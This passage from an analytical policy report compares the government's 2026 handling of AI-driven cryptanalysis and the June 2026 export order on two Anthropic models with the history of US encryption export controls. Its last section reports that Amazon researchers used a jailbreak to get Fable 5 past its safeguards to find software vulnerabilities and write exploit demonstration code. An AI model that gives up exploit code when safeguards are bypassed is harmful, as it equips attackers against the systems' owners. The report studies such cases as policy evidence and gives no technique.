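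Far fewer organisations have to agree than under the voluntary system, which depended on several dozen researchers at different universities, any of whom could decline to take part. Three companies do most of the work that worried the NSA in 2026, and their managers can tell employees to stop. Companies also have more to lose than professors did. Anthropic had switched off two models in June after receiving an export order, so it had recently seen how much the government could disrupt its business.

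That advantage would shrink if the rules covered everyone with access to a capable model. Some knowledge of the findings has also spread. Cloudflare has received a briefing of some kind, and British officials know that a weakness exists. This doesn't mean that either knows how to exploit it, but each further briefing adds people who must keep quiet.

Nationality made little difference in 1981, because authors didn't need a clearance to submit a paper or continue their work. It would matter under a clearance rule, because the United States grants clearances almost exclusively to citizens. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. Even George Davida could still work on his own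 device after a 1978 secrecy order barred him from disclosing it.

Such a rule might reduce the risk of espionage, but it would also give excluded researchers a reason to work elsewhere. They would take their expertise with them, even if they took no secret results.

Foreign competition gives the NSA much less time than it had in the past. Outsiders needed years to rediscover public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis. One Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If a Chinese laboratory kept working on the same problems at the same pace, a two-month pause would reduce a three-month lead to one month.

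This calculation is crude. The 90-day figure refers to models' general abilities, and a laboratory with an equally good model might have less compute or might not think to look in the right place. The public warning made the second obstacle smaller, because rivals now know there is something to find. But the companies have withheld their methods and timelines, which would give rivals clues about where to look and how long the search takes.

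### Arguments over who should decide

Altman thinks the government was right to take charge. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and treated encryption as an exception among AI topics because the state has so much at stake. There is a good practical case for this. A company that discovers a weakness does not know which military systems depend on the affected algorithm or which foreign intelligence services might already be exploiting it. Officials can find out, and can warn suppliers and allies in confidence. If each company chose when to publish, the least careful one would set the schedule for everybody.

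The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, so an unrepaired weakness may help its code-breakers. In this case the agency published a warning, and according to VandeHei it did so sooner than the companies had expected, which is evidence that it put defence first. But a permanent right to see discoveries first would also cover future ones, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if the NSA kept one for its own use.

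Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies could freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian said. The rediscovery of public-key cryptography supports his prediction in the long term. But restrictions that could never keep a method secret for ten years might still keep it secret for six months, and whether that delay justifies the restrictions depends on what defenders can accomplish in that time.

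The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the field's theoretical foundations, favours caution in disclosing discoveries, particularly when defenders need time to assess and repair the damage. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) also welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she opposes slowing the research itself, as a pause would, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she also has a commercial interest in the field.

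Her strongest point is that nobody can prove most practical ciphers secure, so cryptographers rely on those that have survived many attempts to break them. Anthropic's lattice papers were such an attempt on the standards everyone is now moving to. Independent cryptographers concluded that the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic still became "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long term. A pause broad enough to prevent such work would leave governments and companies installing replacements that the best available tools had not tested.

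Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's article in their joint statement, repeating the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This was a fairly pointed choice for companies that had reportedly paused at the government's request. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts insist that controls on research would harm national security.

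VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Soghoian's argument does not answer this worry. A thief would get the method without needing a comparable model or months of searching. AI companies are responsible for their own security, and their results would be an obvious target. In September the NSA and two other agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models' capabilities through "industrial-scale" distillation.

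The risk of theft is a good reason to limit how many people have access, check their backgrounds and keep the results on well-protected computers, but it is a weaker reason to stop the research. A company that stops its research produces nothing new for thieves to take, but it also learns nothing that defenders could use, and it must still guard its earlier findings. The reported request for a small team working with the NSA fits this concern better than a complete halt does.

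### Secrecy with a deadline

When the NSA tried to restrain cryptographers in the 1970s, it had no date in mind after which publication would be harmless. The secret methods protected sources and equipment that the agency hoped to use for decades. The 2026 findings differ because replacements for the threatened systems already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI say the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Once a system moves to them, an attacker gains nothing from using the secret method against its new traffic.

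Software companies already handle flaws in a similar way. A researcher who finds one tells the company and waits for it to prepare a fix before publishing. Replacing a broken cryptographic algorithm takes much longer than fixing a single program, because browsers, servers, bank terminals and identity cards must all support the new algorithm before anyone can switch off the old one.

Some of the work will be quick. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones earlier, instead of several years from now. Google's target is 2029. An executive order moved the federal government's deadline from 2035 to 2030, and from 1 January 2027 newly purchased national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. These dates are ambitious by past standards, since the NSA once estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more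 to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

A 90-day delay is therefore very useful to an organisation that can replace its most important systems within months, but it covers only a small part of the time the federal government has given itself to replace its own.

How long secrecy stays useful also depends on what the old cryptography was protecting. Digital signatures are the simplest case, because a forged signature works only while somebody still accepts the old algorithm. The danger largely ends when systems reject it, but some devices cannot switch. Many check software updates using a signature method built into the hardware, which the NSA warned may be hard to change during a device's working life. The owner may have to replace the device, and until then a forger who learned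 the secret could get it to accept malicious software.

Moving to post-quantum cryptography protects new messages, but it cannot protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied. The NSA believes that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. Suppose an embassy sends a report in 2028 that must stay secret for ten years, and moves to post-quantum cryptography in 2029. If someone recorded the encrypted report, any attack that breaks the old encryption has to remain unknown until 2038.

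Soghoian is probably right that the NSA can't keep such a method to itself for that long. The restrictions are more likely to protect the signatures and new messages of organisations that migrate quickly. That would justify withholding the findings for a limited time, and perhaps the first look, but not a permanent rule about who may study the mathematics. The NSA could still want secrecy after American systems had migrated, because it could still read the messages of foreign governments that were slower to change. Inman made much the same argument in 1979, and it sets no limit on how long the secrecy should last.

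## Export licences for encryption software, 1991 to 2000

In the 1990s the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to Diffie and Landau, and could lose them if officials refused an export licence. Export rules therefore also affected what Americans could buy at home.

### How the licences worked

In 1991 US law still treated most encryption as a weapon. It was on the Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the Arms Export Control Act. To sell an encryption program abroad, a company needed a licence naming the product and the customer, and the NSA advised on whether to grant it. Officials had no deadline and could refuse on very general grounds. They did not have to consider whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere, and no court could review their decision.

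Goods with both civilian and military uses were usually on a different list, run by the Commerce Department. Its officials had 120 days to decide, had to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and could have to defend a refusal in court. They also reviewed each product once rather than examining every sale. Software companies therefore tried to get their products moved from the State Department's list to Commerce's.

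In 1992 the government agreed with the industry on a quick export review for mass-market software. The National Research Council lists the conditions. The program had to use RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with 40-bit keys. Any public key used to exchange those keys could be at most 512 bits long. Users had to be unable to alter the encryption. To check the program, the State Department sent the company a random key and test data, then compared the encrypted result with the correct answer.

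The council could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. It suited neither side very well. Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit message in about a month, which made the encryption useless for protecting product plans. But even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording, too little time to break the encryption first.

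Banks could buy stronger products for financial transactions, and American firms could usually get licences to use them in their foreign offices. Software that only checked users' identities was exempt from the munitions rules. But Kerberos, a program for checking identities, could also encrypt messages with DES, so most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part needed to check identities. Officials even claimed control over products that contained no encryption if a customer could plug it in.

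Companies complained most about unpredictability. The NSA usually decided within a few weeks of receiving a formal application, but by then a company might have spent months negotiating over what the agency would accept. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials assured it that approval would be a formality, but the company was still waiting more than a year later.

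### The move to Commerce and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In November 1996 President Clinton transferred export licensing for commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The order kept much of the old system, although the transfer looked like what the industry had wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the rules on foreign availability did not apply to encryption, other agencies reviewed the applications, and the Justice Department gained a vote on policy. The State Department's licensing officials moved to Commerce to do the same work.

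The government also let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop versions with key recovery, a form of key escrow. It dropped that condition in 1998.

American controls could achieve more if other countries that produced software had similar ones. During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export rules through a committee called COCOM. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 members, including some former enemies. In December 1998 American negotiators persuaded them to narrow a general exemption for mass-market software so that it covered encryption only with keys of up to 64 bits. Members were supposed to review exports of anything stronger.

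The Clinton administration had won a common standard, but the agreement had no direct legal force, and the administration could not make other members apply it. Koops notes in *Crypto Law Survey* that each member had to write the new rules into its own law. Members also kept discretion over individual exports, and some, such as Denmark, had not controlled encryption before.

### What the key lengths were worth

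In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine that could test about 90 billion DES keys a second. At that speed, the time needed to try every possible key would be:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
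| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

These times are for trying every key. An attacker finds the right one halfway through on average, so a typical search takes half as long. A hundred such machines could try every 64-bit key in 24 days, but a billion would need about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key. An export limit of 40, 56 or 64 bits therefore determined who could afford to read an encrypted message.

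Amateurs had begun to demonstrate this three years earlier. In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney challenged others to decrypt a recorded order to the browser company Netscape that had been encrypted with a 40-bit key. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found the key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* records that another effort succeeded at almost the same time, and that some 200 volunteers broke a second message the next month in under 32 hours. In January 1996 an MIT student did the same as Doligez in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. A year later Ian Goldberg, using computers at the University of California, Berkeley, solved another 40-bit challenge in three and a half hours.

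DES, with its 56-bit key, took much more work to break. In 1997, volunteers running as many as 14,000 computers in a day needed about three months to find a DES key. In early 1998, another volunteer group found one in 39 days.

Officials cited the 1997 result as evidence that they could not break 56-bit encryption. That June, William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told Congress that a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need 7,000 years to break a 64-bit message. These claims supported the government's case for key recovery, since police would need another way to read messages they could not break.

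General-purpose computers were a poor guide to how quickly a key could be found, though, because a chip that only tests keys is far more efficient. Cryptographers had published designs for machines built from such chips since 1977. The most detailed, by Michael Wiener in 1993, described a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in about three and a half hours. The EFF concluded that nobody would take the danger seriously until someone built one.

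EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes a machine with about 1,500 custom chips controlled by an ordinary personal computer. The project took fewer than ten people, all part-time, about 18 months. The budget was $210,000, including $130,000 for materials. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching a quarter of the possible keys. Its designers expected an average of four and a half days. At its speed, it would have searched Crowell's 64-bit keys about a thousand times faster than his Cray, for less than a tenth of the price.

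The machine also mattered because someone could use it secretly in a locked room. Whitfield Diffie pointed out in the EFF's announcement that a collaboration across the whole internet can't be used to attack real secret messages, because nobody can hide it. The demonstration made it hard to argue that DES was strong enough for business, and therefore hard to defend a rule that stopped companies from exporting anything stronger.

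### PGP and the printed book

Licensing was much less effective against people who gave their software away. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It combined several well-known techniques and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. PGP first appeared only on American internet sites, but foreigners soon had copies. According to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), the Justice Department spent three years investigating Zimmermann for possible export violations.

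It was unclear which act counted as the export. If an American put a program on an American server and a foreigner downloaded it, either might have been the exporter. The National Research Council found no official document that settled this, but it did find a State Department letter from March 1994 that described two acceptable precautions. The server could accept connections only from the United States and Canada, or the program could be kept in a file whose name changed every few minutes, with the current name displayed beside a notice that the program was only for Americans and Canadians. The second precaution would not have stopped a foreigner who ignored the notice and copied the name.

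Meanwhile MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily recognise, so that a reader abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. The government did not try to stop the book, and prosecutors later dropped the case against Zimmermann without explanation. Diffie and Landau suggest that the book and the dropped case were connected. That is only their inference, but prosecuting someone for distributing text that any foreigner could legally buy in print would have been awkward.

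The EFF used the same method in 1998, publishing the complete plans of its machine only on paper because putting them on the internet might have been a crime. Zimmermann supplied software for printing and scanning the code. Paper would be much less useful for a frontier model, whose weights can consist of trillions of numbers.

### Whether code is speech

Three Americans challenged the rules in court under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts almost never reviewed licensing decisions, so claiming a constitutional right was about the only way to get before a judge, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999).

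Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code of several ciphers. The department said he could, but when he asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, it said the disk was a munition. Karn sued, and a federal judge dismissed his claim in 1996, reasoning that the government was regulating the disk because the disk made encryption easier, not because the government disapproved of the ideas on it.

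Daniel Bernstein had more success challenging the rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had invented an encryption method called Snuffle, and he wanted to publish its source code, a paper about it and instructions in English. The State Department eventually said that only the paper was free of restrictions. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in his favour against the State Department's rules in 1996 and the Commerce Department's in 1997. She objected in particular that the Commerce Department's rules treated encryption software differently from other software.

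The government appealed and lost by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. Requiring them to obtain a licence first was therefore a "prior restraint", a ban imposed before anyone has spoken, which American courts permit only in rare cases. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no need to justify a refusal in court.

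The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government had announced two weeks earlier that it would relax the rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on the website of his course on computers and the law. Commerce officials said that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but might need a licence for the electronic version. In 1998 the trial judge found that source code is mainly functional, "like embedded circuitry in a telephone", and only occasionally communicates ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed this decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information. It did not decide whether the licensing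 rules were constitutional, but sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider under the rules, which had since been relaxed.

American law therefore gives source code some protection, but it is unsettled how far the government may restrict it. The Bernstein opinion was withdrawn and so binds nobody, and the Supreme Court never considered the issue. Even if the opinion had survived, the government might have satisfied it with narrower rules, quick decisions and a right of appeal. The opinion also dealt with source code that cryptographers read. It left open the status of object code, the version that a computer runs and people can barely read, and any argument about model weights would have to begin with that question.

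### Foreign competition and lost sales

Companies complained mainly that foreign buyers would get strong encryption from somebody else. The best-known evidence is a survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. It found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a similar survey had found 18 months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES.

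Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, a security company that also employed Zimmermann. Most of the new information came from websites. The count seems credible because the authors listed the products by name, but it is little evidence of how many people bought them or how well they worked.

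The National Research Council had examined brochures and manuals collected for an earlier version of the survey and found serious faults in some of the products. A Danish product restricted which characters users could type as a key, so many would get less than 40 bits of protection. A British product accepted single-character keys. The council did not think specialised American products were any better on average, but it found that very few foreign companies offered the encryption most customers wanted, built into a browser, word processor or other program they already used.

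Brokat, a German company, filled a gap left by the US controls. German banks could not get strong encryption in the export versions of American browsers, so Brokat sold it to them. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software, according to a 1998 report by government advisers that Hoffman and colleagues quote. The controls had helped a foreign competitor enter a much larger business, since encryption by then brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue.

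Estimates of the total loss varied widely, and most came from the industry. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993. In the same year the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, said that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented computer makers, predicted that by 2000 its industry could lose $3 billion to $6 billion a year in encryption products, and $30 billion to $60 billion in the computer systems sold with them. In a 1998 study, the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

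Much of the difference depends on what counts as a lost sale. If a customer rejects an office program partly because its encryption is weak, the seller loses the whole price, although hardly anyone buys such a program for its encryption. Customers often do not explain their choice, and some never approach an American company. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It accepted a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that to grow, perhaps very quickly. The larger figures are best read as the value of business that might have been at risk, not as measured losses.

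### Why the government relaxed the rules

On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that export rules would largely stop depending on key length. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could export retail products of any strength to almost any customer outside seven countries that the government accused of supporting terrorism. A company could go ahead if officials had not responded within 30 days. People who posted free source code on the internet only had to notify the government. Foreign nationals working for American companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption.

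The immediate pressure came from Congress, where the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, a bill to free most encryption exports, had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives. That was a comfortable majority but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto, and two of the five committees that considered the bill had approved much more restrictive versions. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have taken the decision away from it. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

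Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore and made software much harder to contain. Open-source software added to the difficulty of containment. If an operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers who had its source code could easily add it. There was also no single manufacturer to whom officials could refuse a licence.

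America's allies were also losing interest in controlling encryption exports. A 1999 report to the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that it spied on their companies, and their governments became keener on strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union removed its controls on encryption exports among its members and several close partners. The Clinton administration made similar changes in July so that American companies would not fall behind.

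The government also had an interest as a customer. The military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies would not put strong encryption in products they could not export. Officials may also have been glad to avoid a ruling in the Bernstein case.

The government kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says the policy still included a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption sold to foreign governments and armed forces. The looser rules for retail products also did not cover equipment designed to protect large communications networks. National networks were the NSA's main targets, so the agency kept some control over the exports that mattered most to it.

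### Whether the controls failed

Critics had good reason to say that the controls could not stop foreigners from getting strong encryption. PGP was free, hundreds of foreign companies sold alternatives, and major governments designed their own ciphers. American companies could also legally avoid the rules by selling a program's source code without encryption to a foreign partner, which could add the encryption abroad. RSA Data Security announced that it would help the Chinese government fund its scientists to develop new encryption software.

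The National Research Council found that intelligence officials wanted to delay the spread of encryption and to influence what companies built. The controls had some success by that standard, though officials had never expected to stop encryption permanently. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and American companies supplied over half the world's information technology. Selling a strong version in the US and a weak one abroad meant marketing and supporting two products, so many companies sold the weak one everywhere.

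In the mid-1990s, Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption, but the version it offered for download had only 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace it but often would not. The FBI itself told the council that the controls had quite possibly held back encryption inside the United States.

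Diffie and Landau go further, judging that export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years that the government relied on them. Both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls, so they had little reason to exaggerate how well the controls worked. Still, nobody can say how much of the delay the controls caused. Some of it would have happened anyway, because encryption was hard to build into products and few customers asked for it, even inside the United States, where the law did not restrict its sale.

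The delay in the spread of strong encryption depended on customers who preferred a well-supported American product to a stronger one they would have to find and install themselves. The export rules did least against people who cared enough to look elsewhere, including foreign intelligence services and competent criminals, whose messages the NSA and FBI particularly wanted to read. The rules helped much more with bulk interception of ordinary traffic. An export rule for frontier models would depend on similar customers, and would also do least against those determined to find an alternative.

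The weak encryption also outlasted the policy. When a browser connects to a secure website, they first agree on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s, companies included a weak "export-grade" option among them. Most engineers stopped using it after the rules changed, but the code remained in many browsers and servers.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on that leftover code. An attacker between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The site replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the 1992 agreement allowed, and a faulty browser accepts it even though it didn't request one. The attacker then factors the key and can read passwords and other private data. In 1999, a team with 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer took more than five months to factor a number of that size, after two months of preparation. By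 2015 it took hours. Kehl and colleagues report that the flaw had exposed traffic between Android or Apple devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions, for more than a decade.

Two months later researchers announced Logjam, an attack that also forced connections down to export-grade keys. It exploited a weakness in TLS, the set of rules browsers and websites use to encrypt their traffic, so fixing the browser fault behind FREAK did not prevent it.

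Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of splitting products into domestic and export grades. Without the licensing rules, companies would have had no reason to create the weak option. But they share the blame for what happened later, because they had fifteen years to remove it and most never noticed it was still there.

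## The US export order against two Anthropic models, June 2026

Twenty-five years after relaxing the encryption rules, the Commerce Department wrote a licensing rule for the weights of frontier models. It dropped the rule four months later, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it acted much more abruptly, sending a private letter that restricted access to two models Anthropic had already released.

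### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also created a control number, 4E091, for model weights. Developers would need a licence to send weights abroad if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That much computation would take 30,000 chips about 96 days if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

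The bureau chose compute because it rises with a model's abilities and developers set it before training starts. Compute was a rougher measure than key length, because a developer with better algorithms can get a more capable model from the same amount.

Officials would normally refuse licences for most countries, but 18 allies got much easier terms. The bureau reasoned that a single stolen copy could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that further copying would be hard to stop. It also claimed authority over models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

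The rule exempted published weights. No open-weight model was known to have reached the threshold, and the bureau thought the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal a model when one at least as capable was already public. Officials licensing encryption in 1991 could ignore what foreigners could get elsewhere. Under the new rule, every improvement in open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would have reduced what the government controlled.

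Foreigners could also keep using hosted models, because the rule controlled where weights were stored but not access to them. Foreign employees of American and allied companies could work with the weights without a licence.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that none followed.

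### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

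Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The Commerce Department's order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once and required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody within hours. Its older models stayed available.

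On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American companies and federal agencies, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained unavailable to everyone for the next four days.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic kept the same division in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports.

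### The legal power

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that certain exports need a licence and takes effect without a published rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Officials usually keep the letters secret, and they did not publish this one.

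The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let officials demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for fearing this, but knew of no precedent for applying this second power to every foreigner worldwide.

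The letter also treated remote access to a model as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, an American company that shows a controlled blueprint to a foreign engineer in California has exported it to the engineer's home country. The engineer learns what is in the blueprint, whereas a user of a hosted model gets its answers but never sees the weights. The bureau had advised, in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

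In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the order legally plausible but thought its validity depended on what exactly the government was controlling. A control on model weights fits the law best, but would hardly affect customers, who never receive the weights. Officials might also be able to control dangerous answers, because the legal definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking software. To justify a ban on all foreign access, they would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was a matter of technical dispute.

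The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models, which the diffusion rule had specifically avoided doing. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the engineers. Their estimate of how many are locked out is probably too high, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover.

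Customers would have faced a similar problem if Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build models into internal tools and automated agents. A foreign employee could use a controlled model through one of these without logging in to the model itself.

On 23 June one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. The California company makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. In the Bernstein case, officials had similarly relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing.

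### The disputed bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government did not publish its reasons. The fullest account Rozenshtein found came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable, Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the order was a last resort. Tech Policy Press also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That claim rests on a single source.

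Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. After reviewing the report for two weeks, it said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including a small model of its own and a Chinese open-weight model, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. But Tech Policy Press reports that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research and disputed the word "jailbreak".

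The two sides also disagreed about how much a narrow bypass should matter. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over such findings would halt almost all new releases. This is a good argument against recalling a model for every bypass, but it is weaker if officials have reason to think that a narrow bypass of an unusually capable model could lead to a wider one. They may have had such a reason, but the public has seen no evidence for it.

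An export order was an odd remedy for a faulty safeguard, because American criminals could exploit the fault as easily as foreign ones. American criminals would have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

Some people suspected that the order was politically motivated. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. None of this proves that the Commerce Department was punishing Anthropic, and the department lifted the order in less than three weeks. But the department had published no standard that anyone could use to check its decision.

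Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to stop dangerous releases. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. Amodei wanted officials to be able to block a model if testing found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On 12 June the company said this power should rest on a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Ninth Circuit judges had objected to encryption licences on similar grounds in 1999.

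### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the models no longer needed a licence because Anthropic had agreed to tell officials about any malicious activity it found, to look for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* calls these commitments "the price of getting back online".

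Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the commitments in more detail. The company would let government testers examine its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and compute for joint research, and work on a voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years.

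The bargain resembled the one software companies made in 1996, when the government let them export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop key recovery. In both cases the government used its control over exports to obtain cooperation that no law required. Anthropic had a further reason to settle quickly. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might worry that the government could switch off its products (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

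Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model. The filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's own account, the filter made the product less useful, and the work it was meant to block was routine and defensive.

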